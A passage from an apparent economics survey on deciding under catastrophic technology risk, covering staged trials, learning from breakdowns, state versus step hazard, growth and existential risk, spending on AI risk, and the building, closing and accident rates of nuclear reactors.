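In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) advises running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, but his model gives little support for small experiments. At a μ of 30 percent, a trial on less than 22 percent of society can't change the decision, because the planner would still believe harm too likely even if no warning came. The trial has to cover about 30 percent of society before what the planner learns is worth more than the harm risked.

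This follows from the assumption that the chance of a warning rises only in proportion to use. The assumption fits a harm that appears once use passes some unknown level, if every level is equally likely. A trial on 10 percent of society that produces no warning then lowers μ only from 20 to 18.4 percent. For many harms, a small trial reveals far more. If a drug injures one patient in a hundred, a trial on a few thousand people will almost certainly reveal the injuries, however many people take the drug later.

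Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this in their model. A test on some minimum number of people is certain to produce information. Smaller tests may also produce it, with a chance that rises steeply with size at first and then levels off. Suppose that testing 10 percent of society is certain to reveal the truth, and that a smaller test's chance of doing so is the square root of its size as a fraction of the full test. With Gans's benefits and damages and a μ of 40 percent, the full test has an expected loss of 0.06 and yields information worth 0.54. In Gans's version, the same planner would abandon the technology.

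Even a planner who put the chance of harm at 80 percent should run a test, though only on 1.7 percent of society. The planner would then have a 41 percent chance of learning whether the technology is harmful. Both results assume that the planner can end the test and that only the people in it are at risk.

### Stopping at the first breakdown

People learn how dangerous many technologies are from accidents that are damaging but survivable. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of lithium-ion batteries, which aircraft makers adopted to save weight. After the batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350.

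In the simplest version of the model, a good technology never fails, while a bad one fails at hazard rate *h* and does damage *d* each time. A safe alternative costs *a* per year. The planner can use the new technology until the first failure, which proves that it is bad, and then switch permanently to the alternative.

If the technology is bad, the planner eventually pays d for the breakdown and then a every year, which is worth d + a/ρ at the time of the switch. Discounting for the wait until the first breakdown multiplies this by h/(ρ + h). The expected cost of trying the technology is therefore

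μ × h/(ρ + h) × (d + a/ρ)

Choosing the safe alternative from the start costs a/ρ. Trying the technology is cheaper if μ is below

(ρ + h) × a/(h × (ρd + a))

A planner who ignored learning would compare only this year's costs and use the technology if μ was below a/(hd). In Keller and Rady's numerical example, learning raises the cutoff from 25 to 40 percent.

Once the planner starts, each year without a breakdown lowers μ further below the cutoff, so only a breakdown can justify stopping. The planner therefore decides once whether to start and commits to stopping if the technology breaks down.

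The value of learning depends heavily on how often a bad technology would break down. In the table, a is 1, ρ is 4 percent, and a bad technology does an average of 4 in damage a year, whether through frequent small breakdowns or rare large ones.

| Average time to a breakdown if bad | Damage per breakdown | Cutoff without learning | Cutoff with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 25% | 90% |
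| 10 years | 40 | 25% | 54% |
| 100 years | 400 | 25% | 29% |
| 1,000 years | 4,000 | 25% | 25% |

When breakdowns are small and frequent, the planner learns quickly and with little damage whether a technology is bad, so even one that is probably bad is worth trying. When breakdowns are rare and large, the first one comes late and causes most of the damage the planner wanted to avoid. Learning from use then adds almost nothing to the case for adoption. The success of trial and error with household appliances therefore does not support adopting a technology that might fail once a century.

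Good technologies also fail sometimes, which makes a single breakdown weaker evidence that a technology is bad. Suppose that in the ten-year case a good technology would break down once in a hundred years. A breakdown then makes the odds that the technology is bad ten times higher, raising μ from 5 percent to about 34 percent. The cutoff in this example lies between 36 and 39 percent, so the planner should continue. A second breakdown soon afterwards would raise μ to 84 percent, and the planner should stop. Keller and Rady prove that there is always a single cutoff of this kind, although no simple formula gives it.

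The planner should set the cutoff before the first accident. Otherwise people who have invested in the technology can explain away each accident as bad luck. One sign of this is that the official estimate of the danger hardly changes after an accident that is ten times as likely with a bad technology as with a good one.

Evidence from one user also helps others, as Airbus's decision shows. In Keller and Rady's example, two users who cooperate should try the technology if μ is at most 50 percent, because they learn twice as fast as one. Two who act separately give up later than a single user would, but earlier than two who cooperate, because each ignores what the other would learn from its experience.

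### When a quiet period proves less than it seems

In Keller and Rady's model, users see a breakdown as soon as it happens. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies harm that takes time to appear. In this model, passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that strikes only after a random delay, and the planner cannot see whether society has passed it. Irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet, one of the paper's examples, may already be under way, but nobody can be sure.

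Liski and Salanié define the "legacy" of past actions as the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, given that it has not struck yet. The legacy depends on both when and how far use grew. Suppose two countries have used a technology for ten years, and each expanded its use once, with a 10 percent chance of passing the threshold that triggers a catastrophe. The catastrophe strikes an average of 20 years after the threshold is passed. If the first country expanded ten years ago and the second expanded last year, their legacies are now 6.3 percent and 9.6 percent, respectively.

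Both countries can report ten years without a disaster, but the second has only one year of evidence about its present level of use. If use keeps growing, the evidence always lags behind it. A safety record is misleading if it counts years without a disaster from the technology's first use rather than from when use reached its current scale.

A larger legacy does not always call for more caution. Suppose one more unit of use has a 2 percent chance of passing the threshold and causing damage of 100, an expected loss of 2. If society has already passed the threshold, the extra unit can't trigger the coming catastrophe and only makes it worse.

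- If it adds 1 to the damage, the extra unit does less harm when a catastrophe is already coming, so a larger legacy is a reason to use the technology more. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.
- If it adds 5, the extra unit does more harm, and a larger legacy is a reason to cut back.

In general, when the legacy is π, the expected loss from one more unit is

h/(h + ρ) × [(1 − π) × z × D + π × D′]

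The rate at which a triggered catastrophe strikes is h, z is the chance that the extra unit passes the threshold given that society has not already passed it, D is the damage, and D′ is the damage the extra unit adds. The factor in front accounts for the delay between trigger and catastrophe. With h at 5 percent and ρ at 4 percent, it reduces the loss by 44 percent.

When cutting back would reduce the damage substantially, the best policy can be to reduce use for a while and then increase it again. In Liski and Salanié's pandemic example, infections may already have risen far enough to make the health system collapse. The planner imposes a complete lockdown, becomes more confident that they have not as time passes without a collapse, and gradually lets infections return to their earlier level but no higher.

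The fatalistic policy makes sense only if using the technology less would not make the disaster much smaller. People who say that it is too late to restrain a technology therefore have to show this, and not just that a disaster may already be coming.

### Testing first, then releasing or withdrawing

Guerreiro and colleagues favour a limited trial, which lets a regulator learn about a system through use. The regulator requires a trial only if the expected harm to everyone exceeds the expected benefits, and otherwise permits full release at once. The best size of the test group rises with the value of the information and falls as the expected harm to each additional user rises. The regulator then uses the result to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal.

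A tax on actual damage would work in this model only if developers thought harm as likely as the regulator does. Suppose each user brings the developer revenue of 1, and a harmful system causes damage of 4 per user to other people. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent expects damage of 1.2 per user and would forbid release. A developer who puts it at 5 percent expects to pay only 0.2 per user in tax and would release the system.

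The regulator could instead charge 1.2 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. This would stop the release, but a tax works poorly at the testing stage. An optimistic developer thinks a test will probably lead to a profitable release, so it wants to test on more people than a pessimistic one. The right tax would therefore differ between developers, and any developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

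A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator would choose, so all of them test up to the limit, whatever they believe. Unlike a tax on actual damage, the limit still works when the damage is greater than the developer could pay for.

Regulators already use policies of this kind. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. Developers sometimes limit early use themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

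One weakness of the policy is that the model assumes harm during the test equals the long-run harm plus an error that averages zero. If the harm appears late, as in Liski and Salanié's model, tests will understate it, and running more of them won't correct the bias.

The other weak point is irreversibility. If a release cannot be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues have the regulator skip the test and permit or forbid the system according to its expected net benefit. They reach this result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any benefit from protecting people who have not adopted yet. In Gans's model, protecting those people is the reason to release a technology to only part of society. Gans's model fits better when adoption is irreversible only for the people who adopt, while the model by Guerreiro and colleagues fits better when any release commits everyone.

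### Catastrophes that leave no second chance

If a catastrophe would end everything, nobody would be left to act on the evidence that the technology was dangerous. People could still take each year without a catastrophe as evidence of safety, but this would only encourage them to continue what they were already doing. The planner therefore can't count evidence from use as a benefit, and has to decide whether the gamble is worth taking at all, as in Jones's models.

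A small trial doesn't necessarily limit the danger. Gans assumes that damage is proportional to use, so a trial on 1 percent of society risks 1 percent of the damage. If a single failure could spread to everyone, the same trial would risk all of the damage.

Trials can still help if the technology produces small failures that resemble the large one. An aircraft battery that overheats on the ground is evidence about fires in the air. Small failures are poor evidence if the catastrophe has a different cause, or if it can occur only once use passes a certain scale. Before the trial starts, its designers should be able to describe a small failure that a dangerous technology would probably produce and a safe one would not. If they can't, a trial without failures should hardly change beliefs about the catastrophe.

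Researchers who design learning machines face the same difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error. It proposes a system that asks a mentor for help, gradually becomes self-sufficient, and performs nearly as well as the mentor even when some errors are irreparable. This approach suits an automated surgeon working beside a human one, but helps much less with a new technology whose dangers nobody yet understands, because the planner has no mentor to ask.

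## Checking whether slower growth lowers the total risk

Whether slower progress lowers the total risk depends on how much of the danger comes from existing technologies and how much from new ones. For a society that already has nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, slower progress prolongs the existing danger but may also prevent new ones.

### Danger from having a technology and from advancing it

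*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state and step hazard to AI. State hazard, which includes most of the risk from existing nuclear arsenals, adds up month by month. Step hazard, such as the risk from an experiment at the frontier of virology, depends on how far the technology advances.

Suppose an advance carries a step hazard of 0.05 and takes ten years, during which society faces a state hazard of 0.005 a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.10, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.10), or 90.5 percent. At double speed, the step hazard is the same but the state hazard lasts only five years, so the cumulative hazard falls to 0.075 and the chance of survival rises to 92.8 percent.

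Doubling the speed lowers the state hazard by 0.025, but it raises the total risk if it adds more than 0.025 to the step hazard.

It can also reverse if protection arrives on a fixed date. Suppose the state hazard doubles to 0.01 per year after the advance, and a treaty ends all the danger in year 20, regardless of how fast the technology develops. The probability of survival is then 81.9 percent at the original speed and 79.9 percent at double speed, because doubling the speed means society spends five more years with the more dangerous technology.

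Slower progress may also leave time for safety research. In the first example, the slower path is better if five extra years of research cut the step hazard by more than half, which requires a reduction of about 13 percent a year.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same comparison for a much larger risk. It starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during a rapid period of AI development, a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally. If development took twice as long and the extra time produced no safety knowledge, the state hazard would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent. But in Gan's model, a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the original path can reduce the chance from 75 to 8 percent if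 safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

### Why richer societies may choose more safety

Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) includes a model with only step hazard, in which each discovery raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. Jones later summarised the result by saying that as society gets richer, it may be best to slow or even stop developing risky technologies, for the same reason as in his model of AI use.

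This calculation uses the utility function from the earlier examples, with γ at 2 and a year of life today worth six years of consumption. If each year's discoveries raise consumption by 2 percent and carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth 0.02/0.001 = 20 years of consumption. Society reaches that point after 55 years, when people are three times as rich as today, and the total chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent. If discoveries came twice as fast, society would reach the same stopping point in half the time, at the same total risk.

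Society can also change what its researchers work on. In a fuller version of Jones's model, researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. If γ is high enough, the best policy moves them towards saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could.

Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled a similar choice to study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. He found that the risk first rises and then falls as society develops, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of long-run survival. He also warned in an early draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and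 the returns to research diminish quickly.

According to a *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model ties the danger to consumption, whereas new technology probably causes the most worrying risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the danger depend directly on technology.

### The condition for survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as

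h = h₀ × A^ε × q^σ

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume, and q is the share it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous methods of production. The exponent ε sets how steeply the danger rises with technology, and σ sets how steeply it falls when society gives up consumption. By assumption, σ is larger than ε, so a society that held its consumption constant and devoted all further growth to safety would become safer.

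Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. If the hazard settles at any level above zero, or falls only in proportion to 1/t, catastrophe is eventually certain. Permanent stagnation therefore can't be safe in this model, because the hazard would stay at the level it had reached.

With the best policy, the total is finite only if γ is above 1. The benefit of raising consumption by 1 percent is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. When γ is above 1, this benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a fixed level. The planner keeps shifting resources to safety, and the hazard eventually falls each year by

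g × (σ − ε)(γ − 1)/(σ + γ − 1)

In their example, g and ρ are 2 percent, γ is 1.5, ε is 1 and σ is 2. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, eventually at 0.4 percent a year. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points, because society would skip the danger of those ten years.

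A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up would help if society is still at low risk and the peak ahead is very high. In this model, a higher peak strengthens the case for passing it quickly, provided that society will pass it anyway. If society could stop for good, the answer would depend on how far ahead the planner looks. A society that stopped at the hazard assumed for today would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as a growing one would face over its whole future. A planner who cares mainly about the next century should therefore prefer to stop, while one who cares about all future generations should not.

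### Growth with poor policy

These results depend on a planner who responds well to danger. A century after the peak in the example, society consumes at most 30 percent of what it could. If society never restrained dangerous technologies, the hazard would keep rising and catastrophe would be certain at any rate of growth. Faster growth would only bring it sooner.

Faster growth can also eliminate the chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard of A/(1 + t)², where safety improves over time regardless of technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

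There are good reasons to expect protection to lag. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, points out that companies profit from more powerful technology, while much of the benefit of safeguards goes to their rivals and to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower growth safer. They also stress that their argument doesn't oppose regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business leaders, overlooks the role of regulation when it concludes from their work that risk is "outrun".

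The argument for speed is also about technological progress as a whole. A government that can choose between technologies may do better by speeding up vaccines and slowing work that makes pathogens easier to engineer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add step hazard by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of progress to the power ζ. A given advance takes less time when progress is faster, so its total step hazard is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette, speed doesn't affect this total. If ζ is above 1, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn.

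The safest speed is then a compromise between the two hazards. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. In the opening example with ζ = 2, the cumulative hazard is 0.05 × speed + 0.05/speed, where speed is measured as a multiple of the original. This total is lowest at the original speed. If ζ is 1.5, the safest speed is about 59 percent higher.

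If policy responds well, faster progress can lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1, because it gives the planner a reason to tighten safety. Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 + σ/(γ − 1), which is 3 when σ and γ are both 2. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their formula overstates how easily one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at any number of laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

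### How much to spend on protection from AI

Jones (2025) calculates how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, sets γ to 2, and gives no weight to future generations. He finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

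Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

The 15.8 percent figure doesn't fit Jones's own assumptions, because the equation behind it compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the loss from one year's. Spending at that rate for ten years would use up 1.58 years of consumption per person. The risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, and by then a life is worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms, so the gain would be worth only 0.4 years.

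| Chance of extinction without spending | Jones's equation | Counting all ten years of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 1%, with weight on future people | 29.5% of GDP | 2.7% of GDP |
| 5% | above 23% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | above 23% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |

The second row adds as many future people as are alive today. With the full ten years counted and no weight on future people, spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Large spending is still justified for anyone who accepts those estimates and expects that risk within ten years. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

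### When to stop partway

Economists studied similar problems decades earlier for pollution, where the danger depends on how much has built up. Gan traces this work to Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976). Cropper showed that there may be more than one optimal steady level of pollution, so the right long-run policy can depend on where society starts.

Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/Pollution Tradeoffs in an Environment Vulnerable to Pollution-Related Catastrophic Collapse*, assumed that the hazard rate rises with the stock of pollution. They found that the danger can lead people to pollute more or less. Polluting less lowers the hazard, but the remaining hazard makes the future less certain, which gives people less reason to protect it.

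*Accounting for Global Warming Risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) compares this kind of persistent danger with an unknown threshold that triggers a catastrophe as soon as society crosses it. The threshold creates a step hazard, because any level society has already reached without a catastrophe is known to be safe.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Each extra unit of the stock brings a permanent benefit worth 1, and crossing the threshold causes damage worth 50. If society has safely reached level L, the next unit has about a 1/(100 − L) chance of crossing the threshold. The expected damage from that unit equals its benefit when L is 50, so society should stop there. If it has already reached 60, it should stay at 60, since going further is too dangerous and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer. Tsur and Zemel found that a range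 of levels can be good places to stop for these reasons.

The advice changes if the hazard persists. Suppose the chance of the same damage each year is L² × 0.001 percent, each unit brings a benefit of 0.04 a year (worth 1 in total at a 4 percent discount rate), and society recovers after each catastrophe. The best level is then 40, and a society at 60 should cut back to it. Stopping at 40 does not end the danger, because society still faces a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe every year.

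### Using the wrong kind of hazard

An analyst who confuses state hazard with step hazard can recommend slowing down when speeding up is safer, or the reverse. Suppose a technology is partway through a ten-year advance, and the analyst correctly estimates a cumulative hazard of 0.10 if it continues at its present speed. The table shows the chance of survival for different sources of that hazard.

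| Source of the danger | Half speed | Present speed | Double speed | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 81.9% | 90.5% | 95.1% | 37% after a century |
| Step hazard, unaffected by speed | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Step hazard, proportional to speed | 95.1% | 90.5% | 81.9% | 100% |

Society should hurry if the danger is a state hazard, but slow down or stop if it is a step hazard that rises with speed. A record of accidents during steady progress can't distinguish the two, because the technology advances by about the same amount each year and both would produce the same record.

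The analyst needs data from periods when development stalled, such as during a moratorium or after a cut in research funding. If accidents and near misses continued at the same rate, most of the danger came from technology already in use; if they stopped, most came from the development work. An appraisal has probably skipped this check if it applies the same yearly risk to every proposed speed of development, which treats all the danger as state hazard, or if it treats a pause as risk-free, which makes all the danger step hazard.

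## Nuclear power: building, running and closing reactors under accident risk

Nuclear power carries a state hazard, because a running reactor's core can melt at any time. Society can reduce this danger by making reactors safer or closing them. A utility must decide whether to start building a plant and whether to finish it, the owner of a running plant must decide when to close it, and a government must decide whether the country should use the technology at all. Economists have studied all these decisions as stopping problems.

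### Starting and finishing a plant

*The Adoption of Nuclear Power Generation* (Sommers, 1980) found that a US utility's size, the size of its power pool and some kinds of uncertainty about the technology helped predict whether it adopted nuclear power. *On the Optimal Lifetime of Nuclear Power Plants* (Rothwell and Rust, 1997) reports that utilities ordered no new plants after 1978 and cancelled more than 100 orders, losing tens of billions of dollars. Some of the cancelled plants were almost complete. Pindyck (1992) examines whether cancelling could have been sensible.

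A utility can't be sure what a plant will cost. Nobody knows how much labour and material the plant will need until it is finished, which Pindyck calls technical uncertainty. Wages, prices and safety regulations also change whether or not the utility is building, which he calls input cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is a reason to start building and input cost uncertainty is a reason to wait, as in his examples in the first section.

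With technical uncertainty alone and no discounting, Pindyck's solution reduces to a simple rule. Let s be the standard deviation of the total cost, as a share of the expected cost. The utility should build as long as the expected cost of finishing is below

value of the finished plant × (1 + s²/(1 + s²))

If s is 50 percent, it makes sense to start a plant worth $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity at an expected cost of up to $2,400 per kilowatt. At that upper limit, a utility that always finished the plant would lose $400 per kilowatt on average, but being able to abandon construction lets it avoid the worst outcomes.

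Pindyck solved the full problem numerically for the end of 1982, a few years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. He used a survey of expected costs at 50 to 60 US plants, which averaged $1,435 per kilowatt in 1985 dollars. A finished plant was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt. Differences between plants suggested technical uncertainty of 17 to 46 percent of the expected cost. Changes over time suggested input cost uncertainty of 7 to 20 percent a year, mostly from new regulation. The table shows the highest expected cost at which a utility should build.

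| Technical uncertainty | No input cost uncertainty | 7 percent a year | 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17 percent | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46 percent | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

Without input cost uncertainty, the average plant was worth building. If that uncertainty was even 7 percent a year, the utility did better to wait and see what regulators would require. At 20 percent a year, it should have stopped work on an average plant that was up to about 40 percent complete. Public Service of Indiana cancelled its Marble Hill plant when it was 35 percent complete, but the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio cancelled theirs when it was more than 90 percent complete. An average plant at that stage needed only another $144 per kilowatt, so by this rule cancelling Zimmer was right only if its remaining cost had risen to about six times that.

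Calculating the effects of technical and input cost uncertainty separately can lead to the wrong decision. With 46 percent technical uncertainty and 7 percent input cost uncertainty, combining the separate effects gives a cutoff of $1,518, so the utility would build the average plant. The correct cutoff is $1,293, so the utility should wait.

Pindyck's assumptions favour stopping. In his model, a utility can stop for free and resume later, whereas in practice contractors leave and half-built structures decay. He also leaves out any upward trend in costs, though a utility that expects costs to rise has a reason to build sooner. Expected costs had been rising by 11 percent a year, and he thought utilities could reasonably have expected further rises of 5 percent a year.

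Pausing a project can show which uncertainty matters more. Waiting brings information if the cost estimate keeps changing while nobody is working on the project, but not if it changes only when work is under way.

Accidents affect Pindyck's results only through the regulations that follow them. Agaton (2017), in *Coal, Renewable, or Nuclear?*, includes accident risk directly in a model of when the Philippines should switch away from coal. Without that risk, the country should switch to nuclear power once coal costs $286 a short ton, and to renewables at $284. A 0.01 percent yearly chance of an accident raises the nuclear threshold to $307, which makes renewables clearly preferable.

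### Closing a plant

Once a plant is running, its owner has already spent the construction money and can ignore it when deciding whether to keep the plant open. Rothwell and Rust model an owner who decides every month whether to run the plant, refuel it or close it permanently. The owner should close it when the expected discounted losses from continuing exceed the discounted cost of decommissioning. Rothwell and Rust had no monthly data on operating costs, so they inferred relative profits from owners' decisions, using 7,526 monthly observations of US plants from 1989 to 1994.

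A plant's owner almost never gains by closing it in an ordinary month. Closure becomes worth considering when the plant has a major problem, such as a damaged steam generator or a long shutdown ordered by the regulator. The owner then has to judge whether enough time remains on the licence to earn back the cost of the repair.

Suppose a repair costs $1.4 billion and the plant then earns $100 million a year. At the 1.2 percent discount rate that Rothwell and Rust use, the owner needs a little over 15 years to recover the money. The owner of a 30-year-old plant should therefore close it if the licence lasts 40 years, which leaves only 10 years of operation, but repair it if the licence lasts 60 years, which leaves 30.

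Rothwell and Rust found the same pattern in their estimated model. Under a 40-year licence, an owner should close a plant after a major problem if the problem occurs in the plant's first year or when fewer than 16 years remain on the licence. Under a 60-year licence, closing after such a problem is best only in the last 13 years. They predicted that 75 of 107 plants would close before their 40-year licences expired. About 22 percent would close more than ten years early, compared with 3 percent under 60-year licences. Extending the licences at no cost to owners would double the industry's expected profits and its remaining electricity output.

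The owners in the data behaved as if they would never get an extension. By 1996 none had applied for one, since an application would take three to five years and about $30 million, and the owner had to prove that the plant would remain safe. By 2012, however, 73 US units had received extensions to as much as 60 years, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). France and Switzerland set no final date and instead review each plant's safety periodically, which ties closure to the plant's condition. A fixed date can lead owners to close an otherwise sound plant because too little time remains to recover the cost of a repair.

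Rothwell and Rust studied what is best for owners and took no position on whether society should want longer licences. Older plants in their data had fewer major problems than younger ones, but this is weak evidence about plants in their sixth decade, because few US plants were more than 20 years old at the time and radiation gradually makes reactor vessels brittle. A statistical test rejected the model, although its simulations closely matched the number of plants operating from 1984 to 1994.

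A regulator can include the danger to others by subtracting h × D from each year's profit, where h is the chance of a major accident per reactor per year and D is the damage. Suppose D is $500 billion, within the range of estimates for the Fukushima accident in Japan. If h is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $50 million a year, which halves the profit in the example. The repair then takes 34 years to pay for itself, so closing the 30-year-old plant is better for society even if its licence lasts 60 years. If h is one in a million, the expected damage is only $500,000 a year, and the owner's decision is also best for society.

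### Estimating the accident rate

Published estimates of h cover this entire range. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) report no agreement on its value in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*. For a world fleet of 400 reactors, estimates from past events imply a major accident every 25 years, while those from engineering studies imply one every 2,500 years.

Engineers estimate the probability of a nuclear accident by listing the failures that could start one, tracing the further failures that would have to follow, and combining their probabilities. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, cite a 2008 US estimate of one core meltdown per 50,000 reactor-years. The historical record they use has ten meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 1,450.

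One reason to doubt the engineering figures is that they treat the events that start accidents as independent of the state of the safety systems at the time, as *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains. An earthquake or a flood can break this assumption by both starting an accident and disabling the equipment that should stop it.

The historical rate depends on what counts as an accident. The ten meltdowns that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list include partial ones that released no radioactive material and ones at early gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France. They count the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. Only two accidents in 14,500 reactor-years,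 Chernobyl and Fukushima, reached the top level of the international accident scale, which is one per 7,250 reactor-years.

With so few events, an analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine the record with an engineering estimate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treat a starting estimate of one in 3,500 as if someone had already watched 3,500 reactor-years and seen one meltdown. They then add the actual record:

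h = (1 + meltdowns observed)/(3,500 + reactor-years observed)

Before Fukushima, there had been nine meltdowns in about 14,070 reactor-years. Combining this record with a starting estimate of one meltdown in 3,500 reactor-years gives an estimated meltdown rate, h, of 10/17,570, or one in 1,760 reactor-years. After Fukushima, h rose to 11/18,000, or one in 1,640. The table repeats the calculation for other starting estimates.

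| Starting estimate | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (record only) | 1 in 1,560 | 1 in 1,450 | 8% |
| 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 1,760 | 1 in 1,640 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,410 | 1 in 2,230 | 8% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 6,410 | 1 in 5,860 | 9% |

The choice of starting estimate changes the answer by a factor of four. Adding Fukushima changes it by less than a tenth, because the record already contains nine accidents.

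This calculation assumes that every reactor since the 1950s has been equally dangerous, but most of the meltdowns happened early, when few reactors were running. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore also fit a model in which the rate changes steadily, and find that it fell by about 11 percent a year. This model puts the rate after Fukushima at about one in 31,000, more than three times its estimate before the accident. Their preferred model gives more weight to recent years, and Fukushima raises its estimated risk tenfold. The accident therefore raised the estimated risk much more for someone who believed that reactors had become safer than for someone who relied on the whole record.

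A simpler error appeared in a French newspaper after the accident. An engineer and an economist divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by the number of reactors and by 30 years. They got 0.49 for France and 1.22 for Europe, and concluded that a European accident was certain. These figures are cumulative hazards, H, rather than probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Even if their accident rate is right, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−H), which is 39 percent for France and 70 percent for Europe.

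### Whether a country should use nuclear power

A typical German reactor produced about 8 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in 2010. If a major accident does $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is about $6 per MWh when the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and about 6 cents when it is one in a million. Whether $6 is a lot depends on what would replace the reactor.

Compared with the damage from coal, $6 per MWh is very little. Figures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) imply that air pollution from German hard coal does roughly $105 to $240 of damage per MWh through early deaths, depending on the method. A country that would otherwise burn coal should therefore use nuclear power even if it believes the higher accident rate. If the alternative is a clean source that costs about the same to build and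 run, the $6 could determine which one to use.

*Nuclear Energy, Economic Growth, and the Environment* (2023) uses a growth model in which society can direct research towards dirty, green or nuclear energy and the future is uncertain. In the model, welfare is highest only if society uses nuclear energy, which also largely determines long-run growth. This result depends on how good the alternatives in the model are, so cheaper renewable power or storage could weaken it.

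In *Optimal nuclear waste burial policy under uncertainty*, Ayong Le Kama and Fodha (2009) study a growing economy that buries its nuclear waste and may later suffer an accident at the burial site. The planner responds to this risk by burying waste at a lower rate. The total amount in the ground may still rise, depending on the economy's growth rate and people's preferences, so nuclear power can remain a long-term source of energy. Closing reactors would stop waste from accumulating, but the waste already buried could still cause an accident.

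### Germany's phase-out

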